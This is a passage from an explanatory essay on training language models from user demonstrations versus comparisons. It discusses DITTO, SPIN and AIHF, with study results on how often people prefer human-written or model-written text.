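At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the formula gives the user's sample a 50% chance of being the better text. If training makes the sample 1,000 times as probable as before and the draft 1,000 times less probable, that chance rises to 67% with DITTO's setting of α = 0.05. For a reply of 300 tokens, a factor of 1,000 is a change of only about 2% per token.

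The loss applies to whole texts and does not include information about why one is better. If a draft opens with a cliché and then makes a useful suggestion the user hadn't thought of, the comparison counts against the cliché and the suggestion.

### Twenty authors and sixteen email writers

Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DITTO and compared it with other methods, including prompting the larger GPT-4. The first test used seven samples from each of 20 authors, who were students writing emails and blog posts or journalists writing news articles. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts was more like the author's real writing.

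In the second test, 16 people, many of them PhD students, each wrote four sample emails. They then chose between emails that the methods had generated for new tasks, without knowing which method had produced each one. Each win rate is a method's average against the other methods in the same test.

| Method | 20 authors, judged by GPT-4 | 16 people, judging for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 77.1% | 68.8% |
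| SFT on the samples | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the samples in the prompt | 58.8% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the user wrote and revised | Not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no samples | 25.6% | 27.3% |

The first column measures resemblance, so a draft could lose for being clearer than the author's own writing. The judge was also imperfect, telling two human authors apart correctly 82% of the time. The second column is better evidence that people liked the results, but every email in that comparison came from a model. Nobody compared DITTO's emails with their own, so the study didn't test the ranking DITTO depends on.

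The win rate was about 31% higher, in relative terms, after four rounds of training than after one, but it declined after more than six. The researchers suspect overfitting, in which the model learns accidental details of the few samples it has. The ranking itself may also contribute, since training keeps pushing down the model's drafts however good they have become. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

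DITTO can also damage abilities unrelated to the samples. One author's model solved 13% of programming problems on the first attempt, down from 31% before training, and some models replied that they had no idea how to write code. Switching off DITTO's changes for programming requests fixed this.

### Drafts the participants could see

The 16 participants started each sample email with a draft by GPT-4, which they could edit or ignore. They often changed nearly half of the draft. One participant received a polished draft recommending the film *Inception* and replaced it with a slangy message about being baffled by *Tenet*.

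In some of these demonstrations, the participant had therefore read a draft and chosen to put effort into changing it. That choice is much better evidence than a model's guess about texts the participant never saw. The draft could also include something the participant hadn't considered, which they could then keep. However, DITTO doesn't use this evidence directly. It compares the finished email with drafts the participant never saw, written by the model in training.

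### Four demonstrations against 500 choices

One author also tested whether comparisons could replace demonstrations, by writing four sample emails and judging 500 pairs of emails from Mistral 7B. Training on the 500 judgements brought the model no closer to the results DITTO got from the four samples. The judgements helped when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the samples, but 500 still weren't enough to match DITTO.

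The likely reason is that neither email in a typical pair sounded anything like the author. One of the author's samples invited colleagues for "EYE SCREAM", and no one can choose that style when both options are formal invitations. The Atari annotators had the same difficulty with the agent's early play in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result comes from one person with an unusual style, so the exact numbers may not hold for others.

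This supports using demonstrations to show a model something it wouldn't produce by itself, but it doesn't show that the demonstration is better than every draft.

### Why the ranking suits style better than quality

If the aim is to sound like a particular user, the ranking is true almost by definition, because no draft can do that better than the user's own writing, even one the user never imagined. The hurried walker, by contrast, could be wrong about which route was fastest.

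Quality is more like the walker's case. An email asking for an extension might be more likely to succeed if it proposed a new deadline, but the user may not have thought of that. An answer to a factual question can also leave out something important. In the experiment where each demonstrator knew only one arithmetic tool, ranking demonstrations above every draft would often place an incomplete answer above a correct one.

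Most people who ask for help with writing, such as an email, want it to sound like them and also to be better than what they would have written. DITTO's comparisons can't separate these aims, because each one ranks the user's sample above the model's draft in every respect.

### SPIN and the ceiling

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) applied the same ranking to general question answering on a much larger scale. Their method, SPIN, took 50,000 prompts with reference answers, had the model write its own answers, and trained it to prefer the reference answers. The improved model then wrote new answers for the next round. SPIN uses nearly the same loss as DITTO, but it updates the reference model π_ref to the latest version each round. When Shaikh and colleagues made that change to DITTO, its win rate fell from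 70.1% to 45.8%, so updating π_ref seems to suit large datasets better than small ones.

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training stops only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers. Under ideal conditions, each round changes the model's probabilities from p to

p_new(y) ∝ p(y) × (p_data(y) / p(y))^(1/λ),

where p_data is the distribution of reference answers and λ controls the size of the step. The model becomes more likely to give any answer that it gives less often than the references do, and less likely to give any answer that it gives more often. Quality doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the model gives a better kind of answer 60% of the time, but only 20% of the references are of that kind. With λ = 2, the model's share falls to 38% after one round and 28% after two, and continues towards 20%.

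Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits performance. Their experiment didn't run into a human limit, though, because the reference answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models generated. It was probably safe to assume that those answers were usually better than those of a seven-billion-parameter model in early 2024. SPIN raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, with gains that shrank towards zero by the fourth round.

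Later tests were less favourable to SPIN. When Zeng and colleagues applied it to a similar model, the model's conversation score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 in the first round but fell to 3.29 in the second. With an IRL method, the score rose in both rounds, to 6.33 and then 6.60. This method trains a separate reward model to rate the demonstrations above the model's answers, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the answers. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) had also proposed this approach. Both methods rank demonstrations above the model's answers, so the ranking alone can't explain SPIN's drop. Several of the people who wrote the tutorial had also helped develop this kind of IRL method, so the comparison wasn't entirely neutral.

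### When people prefer the model's text

By 2020, there was already evidence that human demonstrations weren't always better than a model's text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned the models on summaries by the people who had written the posts, then trained them further on comparisons between summaries, using a reward model as in the Atari experiments.

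Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only on the human summaries, the figure was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, it was about 65%, even after a correction for the model's longer summaries. In a separate dataset of news articles, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary.

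A learner that ranked the Reddit summaries above every model summary would therefore have been wrong more often than right, by the labellers' standard. But the labellers judged how well a summary would inform someone who couldn't read the post, whereas a person asking for dating advice may have wanted to be funny or get attention. So the result doesn't show that the posters would have preferred the model's version.

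Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) put that question to the writers themselves in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their opinion on three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the person's rating of it, their notes or their own paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of these paragraphs, usually very little.

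The writers preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases and their own in 16%, with no strict preference in the rest. Convenience is unlikely to explain this because they had already written their own paragraph. Just over half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better. If DITTO had used these paragraphs as demonstrations, its central claim that a user's own writing ranks above every model draft would have been true in about one case in six, at least for the edited drafts the writers saw.

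However, the writers' choices didn't reflect everything they cared about. Readers of the AI versions thought the writers held more extreme opinions, which most writers said they didn't want. Warning writers about such effects didn't reliably change their choices. A learner that relied entirely on the comparisons would therefore learn to exaggerate people's opinions. One that relied on the demonstrations wouldn't learn that many people like writing that is clearer and more informative than their own.

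*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. People judged the AI answer less human-like in 93% of comparisons but still preferred it in 60%. A model trained to distinguish human text from its own could therefore become very good at recognising human answers without learning which answers people like. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators tended to prefer human text when they could recognise it and machine text when they couldn't, so some of the preference for human writing may depend on knowing where it came from.

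Demonstrations also helped with expert readers, who are harder to please. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked AI models and graduates of creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models worked from prompts and examples. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time in a similar comparison.

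The result reversed when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works. The estimated chance that an expert would choose the model's text rose to 74% for style and 58% for quality. This is good evidence that models can learn a style from demonstrations, and ordinary fine-tuning was enough, without ranking the author's writing above every model draft. It doesn't show that the model wrote better than the authors it imitated, because the experts compared its text with the work of other imitators.

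### Training on demonstrations and preferences together

In the usual training of a language model, demonstrations come first, and the reward model then learns only from comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that this wastes information, especially when comparisons are scarce. Their method, AIHF, looks for a single reward function that explains both types of data. It maximises

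w × (fit to the demonstrations) + (fit to the comparisons),

while requiring the model to behave as well as it can according to that reward function, without moving too far from its starting point. The weight w sets how much the demonstrations count.

Zeng and colleagues used a benchmark of answer pairs to test a reward model trained this way. It picked the better answer 72.6% of the time on average, compared with 71.2% for a model trained on comparisons alone. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by about one percentage point. The demonstrations again came from UltraChat, so the result is weak evidence about demonstrations by people.

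In practice, AIHF measures the fit to a demonstration by comparing it with the model's current answer and always counting the demonstration as the winner. Zeng and colleagues call this reasonable if the expert data are of high quality. Otherwise, the result depends on w, the weight on demonstrations. Suppose 61% of people prefer the model's summary to the human one, as Stiennon and colleagues found, and the learner has equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons for this type of summary. With w = 1, the best-fitting reward predicts that only 0.61 / 2 = 31% of people prefer the model's summary. The reward model ranks the model's summary above the human one only if w is below 0.22.
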